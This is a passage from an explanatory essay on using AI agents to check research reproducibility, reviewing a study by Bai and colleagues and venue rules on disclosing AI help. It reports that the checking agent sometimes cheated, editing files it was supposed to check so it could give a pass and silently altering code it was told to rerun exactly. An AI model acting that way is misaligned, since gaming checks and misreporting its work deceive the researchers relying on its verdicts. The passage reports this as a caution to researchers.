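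People and AI agents passed similar shares of the checklist:

| Kind of research | Items passed | Checker's agreement with a human expert | Time the expert needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known findings, repeated by an AI agent | 75.0% | 86.4% | 1.0 hours |
| Open questions, studied by an AI agent | 75.7% | 80.5% | 2.3 hours |
| Studies by human researchers | 78.9% | 80.5% | 3.35 hours |

Reviewers seldom do this, partly because of the time it takes (last column). For a human study, the check alone took longer than the three hours that Arbuzov and colleagues assume for a whole review. The checking agent needed about an hour for a human study and less than half an hour for the others.

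Running the code can reveal details that a report leaves out, as it did in the acronym task. An AI agent had to find the parts of a model that turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO", and it reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked. When the checking agent repeated the experiment in a fresh session, it got 0.72, about 9% higher. The difference came from one line of code that limited the original experiment to the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this limit, so the checking agent followed the written instructions and used all the examples.

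The report was wrong about what had been measured, and no reader could have learned that from the text. It hadn't exaggerated anything, since the true figure was better than the published one. The human expert who checked this output found no problem with it.

Work published by people had gaps too. In January 2026, the code for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the scripts for its probes and for its tests against attacks. In the code for another paper, one notebook wouldn't open because a bracket was missing. David Bau, whose course supplies much of the writing advice in the earlier sections, co-wrote both papers. Even people who know how to write a good paper can release broken code, so the student should have someone or something test hers.

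### How far to trust the checker

Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 outputs. The agent found 67 of these, and 51 that the experts had missed. If all 51 were real, the agent found 118 of the 138 known problems and the experts found 87.

Most of the 20 problems that only people found involved interpretation. In a study of how models handle several languages, for example, the report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13. The code ran and the number was correct, but a human expert saw that the sentence was misleading, because the number came from the translation task alone and readers would take it for an average over all the tasks.

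In another case, the expert wrongly criticised an AI agent for switching to a larger model without giving a reason. The code switched models only when the first one failed to load.

Bai and colleagues emphasise that their agent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but the 67 out of 87 is better evidence that it works. The checklist has about twenty items, so the 30 outputs required roughly 600 judgements. If each problem the experts found was one failed item, a checker that passed everything would also have agreed with them more than 80% of the time.

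They also tested the agent without its main advantage, the ability to run code. One version could read the code, and another could read only the report. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, and both versions marked far too many items as failures. Some of this was inevitable, since a checker that can't run the code has to guess whether it runs. Still, if the student uploaded her PDF to a chatbot and asked whether the results are reproducible, she would probably get a similarly long list of complaints, many of them unfounded.

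A language model can catch some mistakes just by reading, including one in the study itself that an arithmetic check could have revealed. An appendix gives the average number of problems per output that only the agent found as 1.57 for coherence, 2.83 for reproducibility and 0.17 for generalisability. Over 30 outputs, that makes about 137 problems, not 51. This is almost exactly the number that the agent and the experts found between them, so the averages are probably mislabelled.

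The study has other weaknesses. The three human experts were authors of the paper, and each output was examined by only one of them. They also gave the agent's judgements over 4.7 out of 5, and these ratings are the main evidence that the 51 extra problems it reported were real. People with no stake in the tool might have given lower ratings. The generalisability test was too easy to reveal much, and no output by an AI agent failed it.

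The checking agent also sometimes cheated. In early runs, it edited the files it was supposed to check so that it could give a pass, against its instructions. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally changed the copy without reporting it. Bai and colleagues describe the agent as generally reluctant to give negative verdicts, and they responded by restricting its access to files. Newer models are better at coding and may find more of the problems, but users have no reason to assume that they have stopped cheating.

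For the student, this suggests a few precautions. She should give the agent a read-only copy of her code and keep her draft out of the first session, so that the agent can't simply report the numbers it expects. She can show the draft to a second session and ask it to compare. The result might look like this (the findings are invented):

| Sentence in the draft | What the agent found | What she does |
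|---|---|---|
| "Ablation lowers accuracy on plain reviews from 90% to 68%." | Same numbers | Nothing |
| "We tested 300 new sarcastic reviews." | Four of them are also in the original 400 | Replaces the four and runs the test again |
| "Ablating any of twenty random directions lowers accuracy by only a point or two." | The program resets its random seed each time, so all twenty are the same direction | Fixes the program and repeats the control |
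| "The models can judge sarcasm almost as well without their sentiment direction." | The accuracies match | Decides whether "sentiment direction" is a fair name |

The problem in the third row would be embarrassing in print, and a reviewer or her labmate would probably miss it. The agent can do no more about the last row, because running a program can't settle what she should call the direction.

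Rerunning her code might not reveal the bug that shifted her patches by one token, since the same code produces the same wrong heat map every time. To catch it, she needs an agent that has never seen her patching code. She can give it a one-page description of the experiment, have it write its own version, and compare the two heat maps. If they differ, either her code or her description is wrong, and she needs to know in either case. She should also have an agent spend one session looking for problems without a checklist. Bai and colleagues say that their agent seemed to find even more that way, though they didn't measure it.

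### Rules on AI-written text

Some venues require the student to disclose this help, but others don't. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for everything in the paper, with rejection as a possible penalty. In 2025, NeurIPS required authors to declare a model that was an important and unusual part of their method, but not one they had used only for writing, editing or formatting.

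In its 2025 policy, LessWrong asked people who wrote with AI help, as a rough guide, to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. By that standard, a 1,000-word companion post would need at least twenty minutes of the student's attention.

Venues often revise their rules on language model use, so a researcher should read the current version before she submits. Keeping a short record of what she used models for takes very little effort and makes a disclosure easy to write: "We used a language model to edit the text and to rerun our experiments from the released code. We wrote all the claims ourselves and checked every number."

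All the venues hold the author responsible for mistakes a model introduces, so in practice she can delegate only work she can check.

### What to hand over

By that standard, the student can now have a model rerun her code, test it on a fresh machine, check the arithmetic and compare every number in the draft with its source. A false alarm takes her only a few minutes to dismiss, and she can confirm a real problem by looking at the relevant line of code. She can also have a model make simple charts. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The same model did badly at designing a graphic in Epoch's style, cramming in too much information, so she should design her first figure herself.

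A researcher can also use models to write summaries and rough drafts, as long as she treats the text as material to react to. A model may suggest alternative wordings for the sentences that state her claims, but she has to choose the verb, because she is the one who knows what the ablation could have missed.

Choosing the paper's main finding is the last task a researcher should delegate to an agent. She can catch a wrong number by rerunning the code, but if the agent picks the wrong finding, every number in the paper may still be correct, and neither the checking agent nor a reviewer will have reason to object.
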